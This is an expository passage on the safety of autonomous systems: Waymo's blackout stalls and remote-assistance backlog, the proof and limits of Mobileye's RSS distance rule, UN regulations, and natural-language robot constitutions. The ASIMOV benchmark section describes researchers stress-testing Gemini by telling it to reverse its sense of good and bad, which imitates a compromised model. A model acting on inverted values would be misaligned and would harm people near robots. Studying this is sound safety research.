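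Sometimes, however, a car first sent remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it could go, and it stayed where it was until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the electricity company's account in Smart Cities Dive, and text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's chief executive, described in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

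| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | first dark signals |
| 13:09 | main outage begins |
| about 15:00 | outage peaks at about 130,000 customers; Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 17:00 | requests rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 17:46 | mayor reports that a Waymo is blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire |
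| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive replies that all cars have pulled over or are heading back |

Waymo wrote in the filing that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts may be accurate, because a few badly placed cars can cause trouble for dispatchers while the rest of the fleet runs normally.

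Waymo did not stop the service sooner partly because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That protocol makes sense for a single trip, but it kept cars on the streets while the backlog grew.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the state's definition, an average of almost two per car. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

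Somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 of the remaining stops. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests.

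Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car does seem to have done what its rule required. But the software had the cars ask and wait, so the software and the staffing could only work if they were matched to each other.

### How the backlog forms

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). How often the cars need them is not public, and Waymo and six other companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The following illustration therefore uses the real number of agents, but its other figures are assumptions.

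If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes, the fleet reaches dark signals 400 times a minute.

| Share of encounters that lead to a request | Requests per minute | Requests cleared per minute | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 40 | 40 | none |
| 35% | 140 | 140 | at the limit |
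| half | 200 | 140 | grows by 60 a minute |

In ordinary traffic, a staff of this size looks more than sufficient. If cars send requests independently and together average 40 a minute, the number will seldom exceed 60 by chance, because the typical variation is the square root of the average, or about six. Years of normal service would confirm that 140 is plenty. But in a blackout, the cars all face the same difficulty at once, so the average rises.

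The backlog soon grows by less than 60 a minute, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If half of all encounters lead to a request and *w* cars are waiting, the others send (800 − *w*)/4 requests a minute. When *w* reaches 240, this rate falls to the 140 a minute that the staff can clear, and the backlog stops growing. Three cars in ten are then standing still, for an average of 1.7 minutes each. If an answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, 520 of the 800 cars are standing still, for an average of more than seven minutes each.

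When every car in a fleet stops to wait for an answer from staff, the effect on traffic depends on where the cars wait. At the kerb, they would delay only their passengers, but in San Francisco some waited at junctions. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. If ten are standing in one lane and staff answer the nine at the back first, none can move until they also answer the one in front. Smith thinks this is hard to sort out with a system that treats each car as independent.

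The real blackout cannot have matched the illustration closely. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between the start of the main outage and the suspension of service, they would have averaged about 24 a minute. Seventy people who each answered two requests a minute could have confirmed them all. So the answers probably took much longer than 30 seconds, or most of the staff were busy with other requests, including those from other cities. If 20 people were free and each request took two minutes, they would clear only ten a minute, and a backlog would form once about four crossings in ten led to a request. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can also cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

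### Fewer questions

Waymo mainly changed the rule rather than hiring more staff. It can now tell its cars that a region has a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

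In the illustration, this removes the backlog, however many cars there are. It also removes a human check at each junction. The people doing that check could make mistakes. The senator's report describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. But errors by remote workers usually affect one car at a time, whereas if somebody marks the wrong region, every car in it gets the wrong information.

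The change also applies only to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The traffic signals were not the problem. A crowd leaving one place probably brought many cars there at once, as the 50 pranksters did on the dead-end street, and cars stuck in the same long jam can run low on charge together.

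Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. In a Reuters analysis published by the Cyprus Mail, Cummings also calls for backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, and Koopman warns that an earthquake would have been worse than the blackout. The illustration supports a condition based on fleet size. Even if every dark signal led to a request, 50 cars would send only 25 a minute, too few to overload 70 people. A small fleet can therefore get through several blackouts without showing what would happen with 800 cars.

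### Two cars and one badly towed truck

Copies of a program can also fail in the same way without affecting each other. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a traffic lane and the turning lane beside it. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

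Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the company's software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks' directions did not match. A vehicle normally travels roughly the way it points, but the pickup kept moving at an angle to its own body. Both Waymos had the same rule *f*, so similar sensor readings led to similar actions. The second car did not approach in exactly the same way as the first, but the error was evidently broad enough to affect both.

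Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but a mistake by the first would be weaker evidence that the second would make one too. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of strange scene. A program always fails in one of them and never in the other 99, while each human driver has a 1% chance of failing in any of them, independently of other drivers. The average failure rate is 1% for both. But if two vehicles meet the same scene one after the other, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 with the program and 1 in 10,000 with human drivers.

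The contrast is less extreme on real roads. Black ice or a badly placed sign can lead many human drivers to make the same mistake, and a program rarely fails every time in one kind of scene and never elsewhere. Still, people differ in eyesight, experience and attention, so their errors vary more than those of cars with the same software.

The shared program also makes a correction far more valuable, because one investigation can lead to a fix for thousands of cars, including those that have never encountered a badly towed truck. Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions, and every car in the fleet had it by 12 January 2024. When a human driver learns to keep away from such trucks, every other driver still has to learn it separately.

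An update can spread a new fault just as widely, as the honking feature did. A company can limit the damage by giving new software to a few cars first, but if only 5% of the cars have it, a rare fault takes on average 20 times as long to appear as it would if they all did. Meanwhile, the other cars keep any fault the update was meant to correct. A small group of updated cars may also never reveal a fault that needs many cars in one place, such as the honking.

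### Do well-meant programs fight?

If a city's robotaxis came from several companies, they would be less likely to share a fault, but their different programs might conflict. The social scientist Taha Yasseri raised this concern based on Wikipedia's bots, programs that edit the encyclopaedia automatically. Different volunteers run them, and no central system coordinates their work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), a study by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, examined how often bots undid each other's edits and concluded that conflict emerges even among bots designed to help.

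*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) explains how such a conflict can continue. Bots move through the articles almost at random, and sometimes two with conflicting instructions reach the same article. Each changes the text to fit its own instructions. A human editor may give up or defer to a more experienced one, but a bot has no rule for doing either, so some pairs reverted each other for years without anyone noticing.

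*Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) extended an argument about Wikipedia bots to driverless cars. Bots worked together more efficiently on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were much the same, and Yasseri attributed this to differences between their operators. He suggested that a "German-trained" car might likewise misread the unwritten customs of "Italian-trained" cars, and that even crossing a junction could become lethal. He also claimed that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of bots.

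The evidence that bots fight on Wikipedia was weaker than the study suggested. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and also used the short explanations attached to the bots' edits to see what the bots were doing. A revert isn't always a disagreement. For example, if one bot adds a notice while an article is locked and another removes it after the lock ends, the second bot has reverted the first even though both worked as intended.

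Geiger and Halfaker concluded that the supposed conflicts between bots on the English Wikipedia were overwhelmingly routine and productive work. Of 244,793 reverts between bots in articles, 93% were the only one between those two bots in that article. Only 3,583, or about 1.5%, came from cases where two bots had reverted each other more than twice in one article. In the two longest cases, each bot reverted the other 41 times.

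Real fights between bots happen, but rarely, and counting reverts greatly exaggerates their number. The figures also don't support the claim of exponential growth. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, as it does in a swarm, but most combinations may be harmless.

Even rare conflicts matter more between driverless cars than between bots, because a collision can't be undone, whereas someone who finds two bots reverting each other can stop them and restore the article. To test Yasseri's prediction, researchers would need records of how often robotaxis from different companies meet and how often one has to brake hard for another. They should compare these with the same records for cars from a single company, because cars that share a program can also conflict. The cars that honked at each other all belonged to Waymo, as did the two in the Miami Beach standoff.

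## A safe-distance rule with a proof

Collecting records of near-collisions between driverless cars takes a great many miles of driving, so some engineers try to prove in advance that a car will not cause a crash. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued for a proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought society would expect machines to have a thousand times fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have about one per million hours, so machines could have only one per billion hours, or one in 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

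Even a test of that length would leave a lot of doubt. A car that has one accident every *N* hours on average has about a 37% chance of driving *N* hours without any. After every change to the driving software, the engineers would have to start counting again. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. A simulator that gives the right accident rate for one program may give the wrong rate for the next, because the new program may do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

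### Five rules and one formula

RSS interprets the legal "duty of care", the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors based it on five rules:

1. Never run into the car in front.
2. When changing lanes, do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, as long as this does not lead to another.

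Most drivers would agree with all five rules, but a computer can't apply them until somebody turns words like "recklessly" into numbers. For the first rule, the number is the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane.

In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may still be accelerating until it does. Then it brakes too, but perhaps less hard. It must stop behind the place where the front car stops.

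Let the rear car travel at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The rear car takes time *ρ* to react, accelerates at a rate of at most *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*.

- During the reaction time, the rear car covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*², and its speed rises to *v* + *aρ*.
- A car that brakes steadily from speed *s* at a rate *b* takes *s*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed is *s*/2, so it covers *s*²/2*b*. The rear car's braking distance is therefore (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b*.
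- By the same reasoning, the front car covers *u*²/2*B* before it stops, and this distance is available to the rear car as well.

The smallest safe gap is therefore

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while it reacts and 55.1 while it brakes, and the front car covers 25, so the gap must be about 40 metres.

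| Situation | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Example above | 40.4 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Road allows the rear car only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |
| Road allows both cars only 2 m/s² | 20.5 m |

The slippery road in the last row needs a smaller gap than a dry road because a front car that also brakes at only 2 metres per second squared slides 100 metres before it stops. The largest gaps are necessary when the front car may have good grip and the rear car may not.

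### Why a safe car stays safe

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small, which Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues call a "dangerous" situation. During the reaction time, the car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay still until the gap is safe.

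A car that does this never hits the car in front, assuming that the front car never brakes harder than *B*, the rear car can always brake at *b*, and neither car reverses. The proof uses induction, like the one about the two robots at the doorway.

- The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and it cannot have run into anything while it was standing still.
- As long as the gap remains safe, the cars don't touch, because the gap must become too small before they can.
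- At the moment when the gap shrinks to the limit, it is still just large enough for the worst case. The front car brakes no harder than the formula allows for, and the rear car brakes no more gently. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time.
- If it regains a safe gap, it is in the same position as before the danger. If it stops, it waits for a safe gap and then sets off again. In both cases the same steps apply to the next dangerous moment, and so on for the whole journey.

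While the gap is safe, the proof puts no limits on the car's driving program. A neural network can choose the lane, speed and route, and the rule has to override it only when the gap becomes too small. Like the governor that keeps a cart at walking pace, RSS provides a guarantee about a vehicle whose path may be impossible to forecast.

The method also works with many cars. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the robot car's acceleration. The robot car obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others, so the limits can't conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that adding a seemingly helpful rule, such as speeding up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, would make conflicts possible, because the car in front might be braking at the same time. Waymo's two rules about school buses conflicted in this way.

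RSS has a similar formula for sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if the gaps along the road and across it are both too small, so cars driving side by side are safe until one drifts towards the other. The gap that became unsafe last determines whether the cars must correct their speed or their sideways movement. If every car on a road with parallel lanes responds in this way, none collide. Where routes cross or merge, the required responses to two different cars can conflict, so RSS has separate definitions there that account for right of way.

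*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses software to check part of the argument. It models RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. The researchers then converted the model into Python code in a way that made the proof apply to the code too. They could run this code in a simulator and measure how closely the simulated cars matched the model. This protects against mistakes in the algebra and the programming, but the proof still depends on assumptions about brakes and other drivers.

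### Not causing a crash, as opposed to not being in one

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves towards it, it may be unable to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues concluded that a car could avoid every such situation only by "staying in the parking lot". They therefore promise only that the car will never cause an accident.

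They make this precise by defining responsibility. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and from that moment each car has a prescribed response. A car that does not respond that way is responsible for the accident. If a driver cuts in so closely that the car behind hits him, he is responsible, even though he was hit from behind.

When another car fails to respond properly, the fifth rule still requires the robot car to get out of the way if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. The robot car plans its escape by assuming that the other car will carry on as it is, so the escape may fail if the other driver does something else.

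The promise helps an insurer assign blame, but it is less useful to a passenger, who is hurt just as badly whoever was responsible. A fleet could keep the promise and still be in many crashes. For example, a car that often brakes sharply for harmless objects is never responsible under the first rule when someone runs into it from behind. The overall crash rate therefore still matters, even for a fleet that follows RSS perfectly.

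### Ice, boulders and better brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) tested the assumptions against ordinary physics. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast, so the criticism doesn't come from a competitor.

The braking rate *b* is not a fixed property of the car. It depends on the friction between the tyres and the road, and on a slope gravity also pulls the car downhill. If *μ* is the coefficient of friction, *θ* the angle of the slope and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the hardest possible braking on the way down is

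*b* = *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*)

On a dry road with *μ* = 0.8, the maximum braking deceleration is 7.8 metres per second squared on the level and 6.8 on a 10% downhill slope. On ice with *μ* = 0.1, it is about 1 on the level and zero on the slope. A car on that icy slope can't slow down at all, so no gap is large enough. Curves reduce braking further because a turning car uses some of its grip to change direction.

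Koopman and his co-authors calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under many combinations of braking. The gap was 1.4 metres when the rear car had strong brakes and the front car had weak ones, and 727 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. A manufacturer that wanted one setting for all conditions would have to use the largest gap, but nobody would want to ride in a car that stayed more than half a kilometre behind the next one in good weather.

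Two cars can have different grip even on the same road. Koopman and his colleagues describe a front car that brakes on cleared tyre tracks in the snow, while the car behind is slightly to one side with its wheels on ice. In the earlier example, suppose the rear car keeps the required 40 metres but can brake at only 2 metres per second squared instead of 4. When the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 53 kilometres an hour.

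They also found that the formula fails if the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, but the cars may touch while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and can brake at only 4. If the rear car takes half a second to react and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula gives a gap of only 1.6 metres, because the front car takes longer to stop. But 2.25 seconds after the front car starts to brake, the rear car would have gained 9.1 metres on it, which is more than the gap.

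The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so this example does not refute it. But an engineer who used the formula for a sports car behind a loaded truck would be relying on a proof that does not cover this case. Koopman and his colleagues added a second calculation for the moment when the two speeds are equal, and the car keeps the larger of the two gaps.

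Other road users can also exceed the limits. A car that drives into a fallen boulder stops much faster than brakes could stop it. In the example, the rear car would then hit it at about 51 kilometres an hour, despite keeping the correct distance. A front car may also swerve and reveal a stationary vehicle, or slide backwards down an icy hill.

### Errors in what the car senses

The formula needs the distance and both speeds, and an error in measuring them causes an error in the gap. If the sensors put the front car's speed at 20 metres per second when it is really 19, the calculated gap is 2.4 metres too short. If the sensors miss the front car, the gap can't be calculated.

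Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treat sensing separately from planning, and for sensing they give a probability instead of a certainty. Their design has at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers would need around 100,000 hours of recorded driving to check the subsystems, instead of a billion hours on the road.

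The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the subsystems' failures are unrelated. Thick fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. If it made both fail in one hour out of a million, the combined failure rate would be about a thousand times higher than the target, however well each subsystem worked in clear weather.

### Gaps that other drivers fill

If engineers make every assumption cautious, the car becomes hard to use. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. At 20 metres per second, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, and about 1,950 with the cruise-control gap of 32 metres (two metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel).

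A 40-metre gap also encourages other drivers to move into it. If a five-metre car moves into the middle, only about 18 metres remain between it and the robot car. Under RSS the driver who cut in is to blame, but the robot car still has to drop back. If it drives 2 metres per second more slowly than the new car, it needs about 11 seconds to restore the full gap, and another car may move in during that time. The cars behind also have to slow down, and in a line of cars using cruise control, the braking can get harder from one car to the next.

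### Choosing the numbers

One reply to these objections is that the numbers in the formula can be adjusted. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted regulators to set them, with different values for robots and people, and for dry, wet and icy roads. A higher value of *B* covers more of the braking seen on real roads but makes the car drive more cautiously. The choice is therefore partly political, because it depends on how much delay people will accept in return for protection against rare events.

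IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, specifies which kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. It does not set the values, so two companies can both follow the standard and keep different distances on the same road.

Koopman and his colleagues proposed that a car should switch between settings for the rule as it drives. They divide the operating conditions into many narrow categories, such as a dry, flat motorway or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the rule separately for each category, using the worst case within it. When the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, it changes to the settings for ice before it has detected any.

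This shortens the gap on good roads without weakening the proof for bad ones. It also makes the car's safety depend on choosing the right region, which is still probabilistic. The Cruise robotaxi failed at a similar task when it mistook a frontal collision for a side impact.

There is less evidence about how often the assumptions fail in traffic. In 2019 Koopman and his colleagues reported that Mobileye's fully automated test cars used RSS, but they analysed the equations and did not take measurements from the cars. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper by the Mobileye researchers, applies a variant of RSS to cars with human drivers, so that the cars brake automatically before a situation becomes dangerous. Its mathematical guarantee holds only when all road users comply with RSS. To find out how reliable the guarantee is on real roads, a company would have to record how often the cars in front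 braked harder than *B* and how often its own cars failed to achieve *b*.

### Getting somewhere safely

A car can obey the first rule by staying parked, so the rule doesn't ensure that it reaches its goal. The safety filter that kept two robots apart but left them in a deadlock had the same weakness. Computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo and his colleagues therefore extended RSS to "goal-aware RSS", which guarantees that the car reaches its goal as well as avoiding collisions.

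Their main example is a car that has to pull over and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that following the original rules is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a car that keeps a safe distance from other vehicles might never get across the lanes.

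The method splits the manoeuvre into parts and works backwards from the end. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and takes four seconds to change lanes. It needs 50 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least 50 metres before the stopping place. Each lane change takes 80 metres, so if there are two, the car must begin the first at least 210 metres before the stopping place. The method's actual conditions also include safe gaps to the vehicles in every lane.

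*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the logic behind this. For each part of the manoeuvre, the researchers prove a statement with four components: a condition that holds at the start, a procedure for the car to follow, a condition that holds at the end, and a safety property that holds throughout. If each part's end condition implies the next part's start condition, the proofs combine into one for the whole manoeuvre.

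The guarantee applies only if the start condition is true. The proof does not show that a car 150 metres from the stopping place, or one hemmed in by traffic, will get there. The safety property also covers only the conditions written into it. A proof that a car can pull over without hitting other vehicles would not have protected the woman under the Cruise robotaxi unless the property also required that nobody be under the car.

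### What regulators ask for

Regulators could write a formula like this into law. The 2020 United Nations regulation on lane keeping took a small step towards that by setting a minimum time gap, but the UN's 2026 rules for fully automated driving rely mainly on a different method.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted these rules on 24 June 2026. The same requirements appear in two legal instruments, which the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that apply the UN Regulation will accept each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The Global Technical Regulation, which the United States, China and Canada supported, has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January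 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

The central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer also has to describe the operating conditions, run an audited system for managing safety, and monitor its vehicles on the road. According to the UN session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

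Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found no numerical performance requirements in it. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is close to Mobileye's promise. But RSS uses formulas to define what counts as causing a collision, while the draft stated the requirement only in words. The draft also set a human benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

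A manufacturer can still use RSS as part of its safety case. The proof would support the claim that the car keeps a sufficient distance, and brake tests and road data would support the assumptions. The monitoring requirement is especially useful because it could reveal that drivers brake harder than the manufacturer expected. Requiring a safety case seems better than making the RSS formula compulsory, since the formula covers only a small part of driving and has already needed a correction. But officials then have to judge a long argument instead of checking a number, and officials in different countries may judge it differently.

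Some countries may want more numerical requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. US federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so a formula suits them better than a safety case. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

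The UN rules depend so much on wording that the drafters are also writing a guide to interpreting them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 at which experts considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a system might encounter, but some experts wondered whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal again in July.

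## Robots given written rules in ordinary language

Some robots now get their rules in ordinary language too. Engineers write the rules into the prompt, the text that a computer model receives with each request, and the model's answer determines what the robot does next. The model is usually a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. Officials can wait until their next meeting to decide whether an insect counts as a road user, but the model has to settle such questions while the robot works.

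Written rules can cover hazards that nobody has turned into a formula. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, point out that conventional safety software can plan a collision-free path for a robot arm and still let the arm put a phone in water. The rule "Keep electronics away from liquids" covers phones, laptops and power strips, if the model recognises them.

### A constitution for office robots

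Google DeepMind's AutoRT was an early large trial of such rules. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used it to collect training data with 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. Nobody gave the robots a list of tasks. Each robot looked for objects it could handle, and then the system went through four steps:

1. A vision-language model described the camera image and named five objects in it.
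2. A language model received this description and a list of rules, called the robot constitution, and proposed tasks.
3. In a second request, again with the constitution, a language model either rejected each task or assigned it to a remote human operator, a scripted program for picking things up or a learned network.
4. The system chose one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

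The language model worked from the description instead of the image, so the constitution could not protect anything that the description left out.

Three of the rules adapted Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about harm through inaction and ranked self-protection above obedience, because people might ask the robot to do tasks that would damage it. Other rules barred the robot from tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and from lifting anything heavier than a book.

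The prompt for the third step also included 14 worked examples, two of which conflict with the literal rules. The accepted tasks in these two were watering a plant, which is a living thing, and putting beans into a coffee grinder, which is usually electrical. The model had to infer from such examples how broadly the researchers meant their words.

The robots also had conventional safeguards in addition to the written rules. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a limit, and people could stop it with a physical button. Each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots, and staff removed dangerous objects in advance. Ahn and colleagues considered these measures necessary because a model is not guaranteed to follow its prompt.

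In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable. The screening step rejected only 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators turned down the other 14 unsuitable tasks. The researchers also set up five difficult scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and removed the constitution from one or both steps.

| Steps that included the constitution | Remaining tasks that were safe and feasible |
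|---|---|
| Neither | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Screening only | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposing only | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules clearly helped, but one in six of the remaining tasks was still unsuitable. The 77,000 trials on real robots are weaker evidence for the constitution than one might expect from so many trials, because the scripted picking program carried out about 95% of them in rooms that staff had already cleared of dangerous objects. The robots therefore had few opportunities to do harm.

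### Test questions from pictures and hospital records

To compare constitutions, researchers need many dangerous situations, which they can't safely stage with real robots. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated them for a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. They used a vision-language model to suggest a worrying change to each one, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to make the change. They then used the vision-language model to write several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. The contexts matter because an action such as grasping a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

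A second set of questions came from US hospital records of injuries. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up warning signs or leave. The test sets contain 2,273 instructions, and people voted on the right answer for 1,140 of them.

While writing the questions about pictures, the model also wrote rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, to prevent the bad outcomes. A merging program then built constitutions from these rules, adding a rule only if it was new and did not conflict ethically with the others. To amend a rule, a language model invented a situation in which the rule gave a bad result and rewrote the rule to cover it. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

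The scores below show how often the model Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about whether an instruction was acceptable. For the last column, the researchers imitated a compromised model by telling Gemini to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
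| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the best generated constitution added only 4.1 percentage points, and some of that gain may come from how the question was worded. Without a constitution, the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it violates a given text. With only the words "Do no harm", the model scored 86.3%, so most of the judgement evidently came from what it already knew. The constitution mattered much more when the model's own values were unreliable.

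### The same words, a different reading

The robot's fixed rule *f* consists of the constitution and the frozen network that applies it to a scene, so replacing the network changes the rule even if the text stays the same. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of at most 14 of the set's 319 instructions. Which constitution scored higher also depended on the network. One generated constitution beat Asimov's laws by almost five points with Gemini but scored slightly lower than them with GPT-4 Turbo.

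A small improvement in average score can also come with a large change in behaviour. If an engineer replaces a model that gets 12.4% of yes-or-no questions wrong with one that gets 8.0% wrong, the answer changes on every question that exactly one of them gets wrong. That is 4.4% of the questions if their errors overlap as much as possible, and 20.4% if their errors never overlap.

A household robot might have the rule "Do not place objects where they may fall on someone". In the first of three invented scenes, its owner asks it to put a heavy vase on a shelf above an empty armchair. Nobody is sitting there now, but somebody probably will this evening, and the rule gives no time limit.

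In the second scene, the robot is about to put a pan at the edge of a kitchen counter. A toddler is sitting on the floor below, where the counter hides her from the camera. A model will very likely forbid the action if it reads a description of the scene that mentions the toddler, but it may allow the action if it is given only the camera image.

In the third case, a nurse asks the robot to hang a bag of fluid from a hook above a patient. The bag could fall, so a strict reading of "may" forbids a normal part of hospital care. A looser reading needs a limit on acceptable risk. If one bag in 10,000 falls and the robot hangs 50 a day, one falls about every 200 days. Engineers using the safe-distance formula have to choose such numbers openly, but here the model applies a limit that nobody has stated.

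Changing the wording moves the difficulty around:

| Wording | Vase | Pan | Fluid bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not place objects where they may fall on someone" | unclear | allowed, toddler not detected | unclear |
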